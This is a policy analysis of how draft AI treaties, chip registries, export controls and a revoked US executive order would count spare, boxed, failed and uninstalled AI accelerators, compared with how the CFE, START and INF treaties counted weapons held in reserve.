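For clusters larger than a few dozen GPUs, RDP gives a rule of thumb of one spare tray or GPU board per 32 to 64 GPUs. RDP sells servers and support, and the guide cites no survey, so the ratio would need to be checked before being used as evidence of what operators keep. It is also ambiguous, because the spare could be a single GPU module, which would amount to 1.6–3.1% of the working GPUs, or a tray of four, which would amount to 6–12.5%.

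The ratio makes sense for a small buyer. A 64-GPU cluster with a 5% replacement rate and four-week resupply would need an average of 0.25 replacements per delivery period. One spare, the smallest possible stock, would be enough about 97% of the time. For 100,000 GPUs, the same ratio would give between 1,600 and 3,100 spare modules, or three to seven times what the formula gives for 30-day resupply. A large operator that justified its stock by this ratio would hold far more than it needed, unless its parts failed more often or took longer to arrive.

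RDP advises buyers of clusters with fewer than a few dozen GPUs not to own spare GPUs and to rely on a contract for quick replacement. Those clusters may have no cold spares on site, even though someone else is holding hardware for them.

Spare-parts clauses in contracts for public supercomputers would be better evidence than a seller's guide because they commit a supplier to specific quantities or delivery times. US national laboratories publish some of these clauses. The 0.5% and 1.3% figures are calculations and still need to be checked against actual inventories.

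### Who owns a spare at a vendor

A spare held by a vendor can belong to the customer, belong to the vendor but be reserved for one customer, or be part of a common stock from which the vendor has promised to supply several customers. RDP recommends something close to the second arrangement, in which the maintenance company holds the spare in the customer's country and reserves it by contract. The customer then has a right to the part, but the maintenance company possesses it and probably owns it until it is installed. This spare could appear in different states' declarations depending on whether states must declare what their companies own or what is on their territory.

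RDP warns that a replacement GPU from abroad often takes two to four weeks to reach an Indian customer because the parts have to clear customs in both directions, so it urges buyers to insist on a depot in India. If an Indian customer's spares are kept in Singapore, an inspector in India would not see them.

Vendors can also reduce the number of spares needed by pooling them across customers. Suppose ten customers each have 10,000 identical accelerators, 5% of which need replacing each year, and resupply takes 30days. Keeping separate stocks would require 56 spares per customer, or 560 in total. A single depot serving all ten would need only 458, because the customers are unlikely to have their worst months at the same time. If each customer then declared the 56 spares it was relying on, the declarations would include about 100 accelerators that didn't exist. All 458 would be missing from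 the declarations if customers left the reporting to the vendor and the vendor had no duty to declare.

Replacement contracts also make spares harder to count. Under "advance replacement", the vendor ships a new part as soon as it accepts the diagnosis, before the customer returns the old one. RDP also advises customers to keep failed parts until the vendor settles the claim. In a 100,000-accelerator fleet that replaces 5,000 a year, a delay of two to four weeks would leave between 190 and 380 failed accelerators in storerooms or in transit, which could be nearly as many as the fleet's working spares.

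Most of Nvidia's GPUs reach customers in servers that other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assemble or sell, so the vendor is often not the chip maker. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, but their manufacturing partners hold the stock of finished chips, according to Epoch. Nvidia and AMD hold finished and partly built chips but report their inventories in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires assumptions about their cost and how much of the inventory is GPUs. None of these inventories shows how much the company has set aside for repairs.

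Many AI companies also rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who owns the world's AI chips, lists rented chips under the cloud company. Spares for a rented cluster would normally belong to the cloud company too, or to its suppliers, so a declaration that covered only AI developers would miss those spares.

### New accelerators waiting for power

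The largest stock of idle accelerators may be those awaiting installation, not spares kept for repairs. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company had GPUs in inventory that it lacked the power to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He blamed a shortage of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for equipment. Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that the problem was "not a supply issue of chips".

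Nadella gave no number in these reports, so his statement establishes only that one of the largest buyers had uninstalled stock at that time.

The three-month delay mentioned earlier would have left about 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or 20% of everything sold, not yet in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also considers a six-month delay, which would have left 8 million, or 40%. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI has identified, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million.

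These shares are high because sales have grown fast. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If a stock triples steadily every year, a quarter of it is less than three months old and about 8% is less than four weeks old. So even if installation took only four weeks, around 1.6 million H100-equivalents would have been waiting at the end of 2025. If the stock had stopped growing, only chips replacing old ones would have been waiting.

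Actual delays vary. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new equipment after delivery, but by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". An operator with no powered building could wait much longer. Epoch also starts counting chips before they reach the data center, because its estimates come largely from revenue that chip makers can record when a server maker receives the chips. Some of the 4 million were therefore in half-assembled servers or on their way to the buyer, and others were in racks being tested.

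There are far fewer cold spares than accelerators awaiting installation. If the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation had cold spares at the rates calculated for the large fleet, 0.5% to 1.3%, there would be between 80,000 and 210,000 of them. The 1.6 million awaiting installation under the four-week assumption would be at least seven times as many, and the 4 million under the three-month assumption at least 19 times. A declaration that covered every spare but left out new stock could miss most of the accelerators in boxes. This comparison would change if replacement rates were near the bottom of the table, or once growth slows.

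The flow of new chips has since grown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. If installing them took three months, about that much capacity would still have been waiting at the end of the quarter, in TPUs alone.

### Produced, traced and located

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's data to show how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can account for. They report that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and that Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and located 15% in identified data centers.

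The first two figures are in H100-equivalents, Epoch's usual unit, so the number of physical chips is smaller. An inspector who expected to find 20.2 million chips would overestimate the number by millions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025, excluding sales to China. In the TPU shipments above, each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

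The total also leaves out inventory that Nvidia and others haven't sold, so a spare in Nvidia's own depot may be missing while an identical one that a server maker has bought is included. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the total, doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. A free warranty replacement should have little effect on a count based on revenue, because the new chip brings in no revenue and the failed one stays in the total.

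Epoch traces chips by dividing total sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, rather than by following individual chips to their owners. Of the 4.5 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten list as untraced, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, including smaller companies whose names are known. They expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Smuggling makes the division less reliable because a smuggled chip is still counted in the world total, but under the wrong owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

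The 15% is out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put the share at 44%, across 86 sites. The *Methodology* for the same database gives 45% as of November 6, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Part of the increase may come from a different denominator, because Koopmanschap and Barten compare the located chips with all those produced, while Epoch compares them with the compute it estimates to be deployed.

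That denominator covers only deployed compute, so the other 55% should consist mainly of accelerators running somewhere Epoch hasn't found, rather than chips in storage. If installation takes longer than Epoch assumes, the missing share will wrongly include some boxed chips, but its size can't be used to estimate how many.

The limits of Epoch's search explain much of the gap. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. Forty sites just below 100 megawatts could hold nearly 4 million H100-equivalents, using Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centers can also be hard to recognise, because Epoch looks for cooling equipment in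 satellite images and some buildings show little of it. A standard Amazon data center, which can house tens of thousands of accelerators, has no obvious fans outside.

Locating a data center doesn't reveal how many spares are in its storeroom either. For most sites, Epoch estimates the power available to the computers, often from the size and number of cooling units, and divides it by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. A thousand boxed accelerators in the same building change neither number. Epoch also expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is too imprecise to detect a cold stock of 0.5% or 1.3%.

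A count of boxed accelerators would have to come from the companies that hold them. Some should be able to count theirs, since RDP advises operators to record every spare by serial number and log every swap.

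## Which spares proposed and existing rules would count

An operator that knows how many boxed accelerators it holds will still declare only those that a rule covers. Coverage is hardest to settle under rules that apply to groups of chips above a certain size, because their wording must make clear whether a stack of boxed chips counts as a group.

Six invented cases bring out the differences:

- a hot spare in a rack that the state has already declared
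- 500 boards in the operator's own warehouse, away from any data center
- the same 500 boards in a vendor's depot
- 40 separate stores, each holding 15 H100-equivalents
- failed boards awaiting repair
- new racks in a building that has no power yet

Each board carries eight H100s, a common number for Nvidia servers, so the 500 boards amount to 4,000 H100-equivalents. The 40 stores hold 600 in total.

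### When a stack of boxes is a cluster

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed text to test. Article II defines the treaty's main unit, the covered chip cluster, as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a covered cluster by accident. Sixteen H100s would also need about two years to complete a training run large enough to be banned under the draft.

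Under the draft, chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions: they are physically co-located, the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or a network lets them run workloads together. Co-location is enough by itself, so the chips don't have to be running together. One of the draft's examples is three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building, with no mention of a cable between them. On this reading, two spare Ironwood boards stored together, with four TPUs each, would count as a covered cluster, at almost 19 H100-equivalents. The 500 boards in a warehouse make up 250 such pairs.

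A smaller stock can count as a covered cluster if its chips have more memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total in 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the limit, while 15 H100s would not.

The threshold applies to "aggregate effective computing capacity". A state that preferred to leave out its boxed spares could argue that they have no "effective" capacity, since a boxed board can't compute anything until someone installs it. The drafters' notes offer some support for this, because they describe clusters as "sets of interconnected chips" and warn that private citizens could build a cluster from "loose" chips, which implies that loose chips are not already a cluster.

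The case for including boxed chips is stronger. Article II measures the threshold by "the sum of per-chip TPP" (total processing performance), and a chip's TPP is the same whether or not it is installed. The notes require monitoring of any chips above the threshold that "could be configured" for AI, and boxed chips could be. Article V also has a rule for surplus chips, which would achieve little if unplugging a chip removed it from the treaty. Negotiators could settle the question by adding "whether or not installed, powered or connected" to the definition.

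For the state in the opening example, up to 700 of its 10,000 H100s depend on which reading the parties adopt.

### Where the draft lets spares be

Under Article V, a state must keep every covered cluster in its jurisdiction in a facility that it has declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors can visit. An operator could keep its 500 boards in a declared warehouse, because the facility doesn't have to be a data center. But an ordinary spare-parts depot would be poorly suited, because states should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computer hardware. The technical body can also make a state merge its sites if there are too many to monitor, which would limit the number of local depots.

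The duty to declare depends on jurisdiction rather than ownership, so the state where the vendor's depot is located must declare the boards there, whoever owns them. If that state is outside the treaty, the boards don't appear in any register. Treaty members would need authorization to send more chips there, and under the draft the default is to refuse it.

Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of how chips are used at declared clusters. If a warehouse of boxed chips were declared as a cluster, it would need constant monitoring even though the chips were not in use. Even operators with nothing to hide would therefore have a practical reason to argue that boxed chips are not a cluster.

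Article V lets chips with a combined capacity below 16 H100-equivalents stay in undeclared places, as long as nobody combines them into a covered cluster, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for banned training. States also may not "disaggregate" chips to bring a set below the threshold.

Whether the 40 stores of 15 are legal therefore depends on their history. If the operator had 600 H100s in one warehouse and spread them over 40 addresses to avoid declaring them, it broke the ban on splitting. If it had always kept 15 at each of 40 sites, every store is exempt and none of the 600 appears in the register. Article V sets no limit on how many exempt stores one owner may have. An inspector would also struggle to prove that an operator divided its stock to avoid declaring it, because operators have a sound commercial reason to keep spares close to the machines they fit.

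The draft also sets no minimum distance for two stores to count as separate. Its example is of servers in the same building, so it is unclear whether 40 sheds on one industrial estate are co-located. Neither Article II nor the exception covers a store of exactly 16 H100s, or two boards, because Article II applies to sets above 16 and the exception to stocks below 16.

The exception would mainly help small operators. With a 5% annual replacement rate and 30-day resupply, the formula for cold stock gives 15 spares for a fleet of about 2,000 H100s. Even an operator of that size would have to store its spares off site to qualify, because spares in the same building as the cluster are co-located with it.

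### Registers, transfers and broken chips

States have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to submit a register of their covered clusters, and they must update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States don't have to report whether a chip is working or spare, so a hot spare in a declared rack is listed like any other chip.

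Some entries would go out of date between updates. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators that replaces 5% a year swaps about 1,230 in 90 days. An inspector who arrived just before an update could find more than a thousand mismatched serial numbers even though the operator had followed every rule.

States must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. The clause isn't limited to covered clusters, so read literally it applies even to a single spare leaving an exempt store. It probably doesn't apply to carrying a board from a storeroom to a rack in the same building, but Article V doesn't define "transfer". Sending a board from the warehouse or the vendor's depot would clearly require notice. The emergency procedure covers only safety and security, not breakdowns, so the notice period would delay repairs that need a part from either place by two weeks, which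 is a long time for a repair.

Failed boards awaiting repair keep their full rating. Paragraph 7 of Article V treats "broken, defective, surplus, or otherwise decommissioned" chips as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. A state therefore couldn't shrink its declaration by listing sound hardware as under repair. ("Surplus" might also include spares, which Article V doesn't mention by name, but in this list it more naturally means chips that the owner no longer needs.)

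This rule would push the declared total above the number of usable accelerators. If the same fleet of 100,000 replaces 5,000 accelerators in a year and nobody destroys the old ones, the register will list 105,000. The rule would also complicate repairs. Paragraph 7 bans salvaging components from broken chips without authorization, so a workshop would need permission to use parts from one dead board to fix another. Returning a failed board to the vendor under warranty would count as a transfer and require its own 14-day notice.

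The draft covers new racks awaiting power more clearly than other idle hardware. It names Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack as an example of a covered cluster and doesn't require the rack to have been switched on. Article VI also requires the technical body to coordinate tracking of all newly made AI chips until they are installed in a declared cluster.

As a side effect of that clause, a cold spare made after the treaty takes effect would stay tracked for as long as it remained in its box, even in a store of 15, while an identical board made a year before the treaty could go untracked in the same store. The small-stock exception would therefore matter less as older chips wore out.

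Article VI also allows the treaty's executive council to cap annual chip production at a level that permits "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion" but prevents stockpiling. To set that cap, the council would have to decide how many spares are reasonable. The register requires no such judgment because it lists chips regardless of their purpose.

Scher and colleagues mention a phased alternative in which states would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. A warehouse with 4,000 boxed H100s would be declared late in that sequence, and might not be covered at all because the schedule is based on data centers. Scher and colleagues concede that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

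### Counting every chip

In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes a scheme that starts from the individual chip, so it doesn't need to define a cluster. Baker uses it to show that inspectors could check chip accounts mainly with methods already used under nuclear treaties, and states explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion.

In this scheme, states report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip in their territory. Data-center-quality chips are allowed only in production facilities, data centers, storage facilities, elimination facilities (where operators destroy them), or in transit between these places. Time in transit is limited, which would stop an operator from keeping spares in transit indefinitely, though Baker doesn't suggest a number of days.

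Storage facilities are on the list, so the 500 boards count both in the operator's warehouse and at the vendor, and each is counted in the state where it is stored. The new racks count from the day they leave the factory. There is no minimum size for stores of data-center-quality chips, so each of the 40 stores would have to register as a separate storage facility. Baker acknowledges that ordinary commodity chips owned by individuals would need separate treatment to avoid a loophole.

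Baker's list of facilities doesn't include repair shops. A failed board stays in the accounts until an elimination facility destroys it, and a repair company can legally hold one only if its workshop registers as a production or storage facility. Baker also suggests that facilities might have to hold chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that an operator couldn't keep telling inspectors that the chips they asked for had just left. That rule would need an exception for spares, because a vendor's depot exists to ship parts immediately.

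An undeclared store of 15 chips would break the rule, but Baker's verification methods would be unlikely to expose it. They are meant to detect "many" chips at undeclared locations, and the cost estimates are based on the assumption that a serious violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year.

Registries are a common form of chip-by-chip rule. Koopmanschap and Barten found a chip location registry in seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements they compared. How well a registry captures spares depends on which events an owner must report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a proposal for mandatory reporting of possession, transfer and decommissioning. Possession covers all six cases, because an owner possesses a chip whether it is running, boxed or broken. Decommissioning is less precise, because an owner might be able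 to take a working board off the registry by calling it decommissioned. Paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft prevents this.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction and compares it to nuclear material accounting. A failed board would therefore stay in the registry until it was destroyed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that companies in the chip supply chain should document storage as well as transfers, which would cover spares held in vendor depots. Spares too old to be tracked this way could still be useful, because *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that newer training methods can combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

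### Thresholds and verification studies

Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set thresholds in operations per second. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require a license above 10^17, or about 100 H100-equivalents, and Anthony Aguirre would require one above 10^18, or about 1,000. The 500 boards, at 4,000 H100-equivalents, exceed both thresholds. Each store of 15 is below both, but all 40 stores together hold 600 H100-equivalents, which is above Miotti's threshold and below Aguirre's. Under Miotti's proposal, whether the stores count therefore depends on whether the limit applies to a site or an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten say an agreement must monitor all combinations of chips above its threshold, which would include the 40 stores if their owner could use them together.

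Four of the eight proposals set no threshold because they are studies of verification methods, not complete agreements. They don't determine the outcome of the six cases, but their stated targets give some indication of which spares would matter.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. One of its goals is to confirm that nobody has hidden data centers or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" that could be used for violations. A warehouse with 4,000 H100s is large enough to fall within that focus, even though it isn't a data center. The 40 stores, which hold 600 H100s in total, are below the study's scale.

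*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives small sites more weight. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, which means rules have to reach small data centers too. But the regulation it analyzes concerns computations in data centers, so it would cover a store of 15 boxed chips only once someone switched them on.

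The customs checks that Wasil and colleagues propose could detect boxed spares. Analysts would treat a sudden surge in imports of high-performance GPUs, far beyond the known requirements of a region's declared facilities, as a sign of non-compliance. If an operator bought three years' worth of spares for a discontinued model, analysts could mistake the purchase for a secret expansion unless the agreement had already set out how many spares a declared facility may need.

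### Rules that start with a connected cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, was the closest the United States has come to a general compute declaration. It told the Department of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, along with its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

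This definition includes hot spares, because they are in the data center and on the network, and a theoretical maximum includes idle machines. It excludes the boxed spares in the warehouse, at the vendor and in the 40 stores, because they have no network connection. A failed board on a workbench is excluded for the same reason, though one still in its rack might count toward the maximum.

Spares could even decide whether an operator had to report. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations per second is about 101,000 H100s. An operator with 96,000 working H100s and 6,000 hot spares would be above the threshold. If it unplugged the spares and put them in boxes, it would be below, with the same hardware in the same building. (The order didn't specify a precision. At 8 bits the threshold is only about 51,000 H100s.)

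New racks awaiting power are harder to classify. They are not yet a connected cluster, but their owner is plainly developing one, and the order covered development as well as possession. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made this clearer by requiring quarterly reports that included plans for the next six months. The proposal kept a network condition, raised to 300 gigabits per second, so it would still have omitted boxed spares. The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

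A connected-cluster rule suits a government that wants to know who could train a large model now. It is less suitable for a treaty, because the other parties also need to know what accelerators a state could soon connect.

### What US export rules do with spare parts

US export controls regulate spare parts directly but don't count them for a declaration. License Exception RPL, part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets companies send one-for-one replacement parts abroad for equipment they lawfully exported, without a new license. The old parts must be returned or destroyed. The exception appears to bar parts that the customer would hold abroad as spares. However, it lets an exporter replace spares used in repairs if the original stock was authorized to accompany the equipment.

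If a foreign operator needs a US license for its accelerators and leaves its cold spares out of the original application, the vendor may have to keep those boards in the United States and send one after each failure. Under a treaty that counts accelerators by location, the boards would then appear in the American declaration even though they support a cluster elsewhere.

Congress was also close to passing a law on tracking exported chips, the Chip Security Act. Republicans and Democrats had backed it for months, and in early December 2026 House and Senate leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

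The available wording comes from earlier versions of the Chip Security Act. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several mechanisms for tracking a chip, including periodic audits or inventories at the user's approved destination, certification by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and location checks in which a chip responds to a signal from a trusted server. An August 2025 amendment text from the US House of Representatives (2025) would have required such a mechanism before an export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes similar language from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026.

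These texts apply when a chip moves abroad, whether or not it is running. An exported board in a warehouse would need a tracking mechanism just like one in a rack, and the quoted passages set no minimum quantity that would exempt the 40 stores. A boxed board can't respond to a server, so its owner would need an inventory or a certification instead. A vendor's depot is a harder case because it may not be the user's approved destination. Spares that stay in the United States fall outside the requirement. Even for exported chips, the quoted provisions are meant to detect illegal diversion and don't produce a national total that other states could see.

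### The six cases side by side

For the Chip Security Act, "covered" means that an exported chip would need a tracking mechanism, not that anyone would declare it to another state. The column follows the Act's March 2026 wording, which may differ from the final law.

| Case | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Chip-by-chip scheme (Baker) | Registry of possession | 2023 US order (revoked) | Chip Security Act (exported chips only) |
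|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spare in a declared rack | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts if the cluster is above the threshold | Covered |
| 500 boards in the operator's warehouse | Probably counts; unclear because of "effective" capacity | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Covered |
| The same boards in a vendor's depot | As above, in the state where the depot is | Counts in the state where the depot is | Counts; unclear whether vendor or customer reports | Doesn't count | Unclear whether the depot is an approved destination |
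| 40 stores of 15 H100-equivalents | Exempt if always separate, illegal if split to evade; new chips still tracked | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Covered |
| Failed boards awaiting repair | Treated as functional until certified destruction; unclear if boxed chips don't count | Counts until destroyed; unclear whether a workshop is a permitted place | Counts until decommissioned; unclear who decides | Unclear in the rack, doesn't count outside it | Probably covered |
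| New racks awaiting power | Counts | Counts | Counts | Unclear until connected | Covered |

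## How arms-control treaties counted weapons in reserve

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem decades before anyone proposed counting chips. Armed forces keep tanks in depots and missiles in storage, partly to replace equipment that breaks, and stored weapons can go back into service. Between 1987 and 2010, Washington and Moscow signed four treaties, one of them with their European allies, that treated such reserves in four different ways.

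### One ceiling for everything, a lower one for active units

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the heavy weapons of two groups of states, NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Article IV allowed each group 20,000 tanks, of which no more than 16,500 could be in active units (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, 1993). A group with all 20,000 therefore had to keep at least 3,500 of them, or 17.5%, in "designated permanent storage sites". The minimum stored share was 15% for artillery and 9% for armoured combat vehicles. The treaty also limited each group's total combat aircraft and attack helicopters, but it set no separate limit for those in active units.

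A US analysis of the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX*, gives two reasons for the storage rules. NATO wanted to protect the large stocks of equipment that the United States kept ready in Germany, and fewer weapons in active units would make a surprise attack harder.

A stored tank is as good as an active one once it has a crew, so the negotiators told stored tanks from active ones by location instead of condition. Under Article X, a storage site needed a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. It could not contain a training area, and only staff who guarded, ran or maintained it could be based there. Tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery stored anywhere else in the treaty's area counted as active, so a state gained nothing by leaving them in an unlisted depot.

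Article X also restricted the removal of equipment. For maintenance, a state could remove up to 10% of a site's holdings in each category or ten items, whichever was less, without giving notice. Any other removal required 42 days' notice, and the state usually had to return the equipment within another 42 days.

Broken and obsolete weapons that a state had decommissioned and was waiting to dispose of didn't count toward the ceilings, but Article IX limited these to 1% of the state's declared total or 250 items, whichever was greater. According to the US analysis, this limit was meant to stop states from stockpiling decommissioned weapons. Article III exempted a few other groups, such as weapons still being manufactured or awaiting export. A state that reported unusually high numbers of exempt weapons in more than two annual exchanges in a row had to explain them if asked.

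### A separate ceiling for spare missiles

The 1991 START treaty, later called START I, limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, a missile that was not in a launcher was "non-deployed". Article II limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and Article IV capped part of the reserve (State Department, *START Treaty*). Each side could have at most 250 non-deployed intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers, including no more than 125 for launchers on trains, and at most 110 non-deployed mobile launchers.

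Article IV set no overall ceiling on spare missiles for silos or submarines. The negotiators probably worried more about mobile launchers, because these could meet a spare missile out of sight and reload. Other clauses fit this explanation. Article V banned rapid-reload systems. The maintenance facility of a mobile-missile base could hold only two spare missiles of each type, which had to be stored apart from any spare launchers. Storage facilities had to be at least 100 kilometres from the bases that used their missiles.

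Several of START I's counting rules would settle arguments about boxed accelerators. A missile came under the treaty as soon as it left the factory. A sealed launch canister counted as holding a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was fired or removed for elimination, so neither side could claim that its canisters were empty. A missile taken out of its launcher for repair still counted as deployed if no other missile replaced it.

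### Tracking spares without a ceiling

New START, signed in 2010, dropped the cap on spare missiles but limited the number of launchers for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), it allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. A US analysis written for the Senate, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, explains that the limit of 800 was meant to prevent "break out", in which a state suddenly exceeds its limits by bringing stored launchers into service. The two governments extended the treaty once, to February 5, 2026.

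Each side still had to account for its spares. Each missile carried a unique identifier. When a crew removed a missile from its launcher for any reason, both became non-deployed, and their owner had to notify the other side within five days so that the treaty's database stayed current. Spare missiles had to stay at declared facilities, except when in transit between them for up to 30 days at a time. Inspectors at a base could check the declared numbers of both deployed and non-deployed missiles.

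Much of this came from START I. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* for that treaty also set a five-day deadline and required the identifier of any missile made for a mobile launcher.

*Does “New START” Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, a post on the opinion blog New Paradigms Forum, objected that Russia could send a reload vehicle after each mobile launcher with as many spare missiles as it liked. The launcher would count toward the treaty's limit of 800, but the spare missiles wouldn't count toward any limit. This gap matters if a launcher can survive long enough to fire twice. New START's designers either accepted that risk in return for simpler rules or thought it was small.

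### A ban on deployed and spare missiles alike

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles. Article IV required each side to eliminate all its intermediate-range missiles, deployed and non-deployed, along with their launchers and support equipment, within three years (Reagan Library, 1987). Article V required the same for shorter-range missiles within 18 months (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

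A complete ban is the easiest of the four rules to apply to spares. Any missile that either side still has after the deadline is a violation, so nobody has to define a spare, estimate how many a state needs or check which missiles are in launchers.

### Tanks moved beyond the Urals

CFE's rule for stored weapons was strict, but it applied only in Europe, west of the Ural Mountains. Before the signing on November 19, 1990, the Soviet Union moved about 57,000 weapons east of the Urals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. If they had stayed in Europe, Moscow would have had to destroy most of them.

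A week before the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that nearly 17,000 of these weapons were tanks, and that the Warsaw Pact would now have to destroy only about half of the 100,000 weapons once expected. Soviet officials gave a lower number of tanks, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They said they had sent 8,000 to units in Asia or depots beyond the Urals, and had destroyed, exported or converted another 4,000. The treaty's data exchange couldn't settle the difference because it didn't have to include anything east of the Urals.

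*The CFE Treaty*, a congressional account from the Federation of American Scientists, attributes the withdrawals to unilateral Soviet cuts, to agreements with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and to the Soviet military's wish to avoid destroying the weapons. The transfer broke no commitment, but NATO considered it contrary to the spirit of the talks. In June 1991, Moscow responded to the criticism by pledging to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons, about a quarter of the total. Russia later set 2000 as the deadline.

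Under Article VIII, the number of weapons a state had to eliminate depended on how many it held in Europe when the treaty was signed or when it took effect, whichever number was greater. Moving a tank out of Europe could therefore reduce its owner's obligation only if the tank left before the signing.

A compute declaration limited to data centers would leave out accelerators in storage, as the CFE treaty left out weapons in Siberia. Operators could move boxed accelerators into warehouses without breaking a rule, and some would have ordinary reasons to do so. The MIRI draft's wider scope avoids this problem within member states, but during the years of negotiation a company could still ship its spares to a state that didn't plan to join. An earlier baseline would help, such as a duty to report all accelerators held on the day talks began and what has happened to them since.

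NATO at least knew about the move, because tens of thousands of tanks and guns are hard to transport unnoticed. Moving a few thousand accelerators would attract far less attention, so other states might not know what a declaration had left out.

Moscow also tried to exclude weapons that never left Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by* describes almost 5,500 items that the Soviet Union left out of its count because they belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, rocket forces and civil defence. The other 21 signatories rejected this, and the treaty's text strongly supported them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* explains that CFE counted every weapon of the listed types in its area, whichever organisation held it, unless a specific exception applied. A compute treaty written the same way would count a board whether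 its owner called it a spare, a test unit or stock for sale. A treaty that instead listed which holdings to include would encourage owners to relabel their boards.

### Missiles that belonged to another state

The INF Treaty had a different weakness, because it required the two parties to destroy only their own missiles. In early 1990, after communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, a news report revealed that East Germany had SS-23s, a Soviet missile type that the treaty banned. Soviet officials then told Washington that they had sent such missiles to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, the Associated Press (1990) reported. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) later put the total at 72 missiles, 24 for each country.

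The 72 missiles in the later count were more than a fifth of known Soviet production of the SS-23. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported in March 1990 that 96 missiles would be about 30% of that production. At the time, American officials thought that Czechoslovakia alone might have 72.

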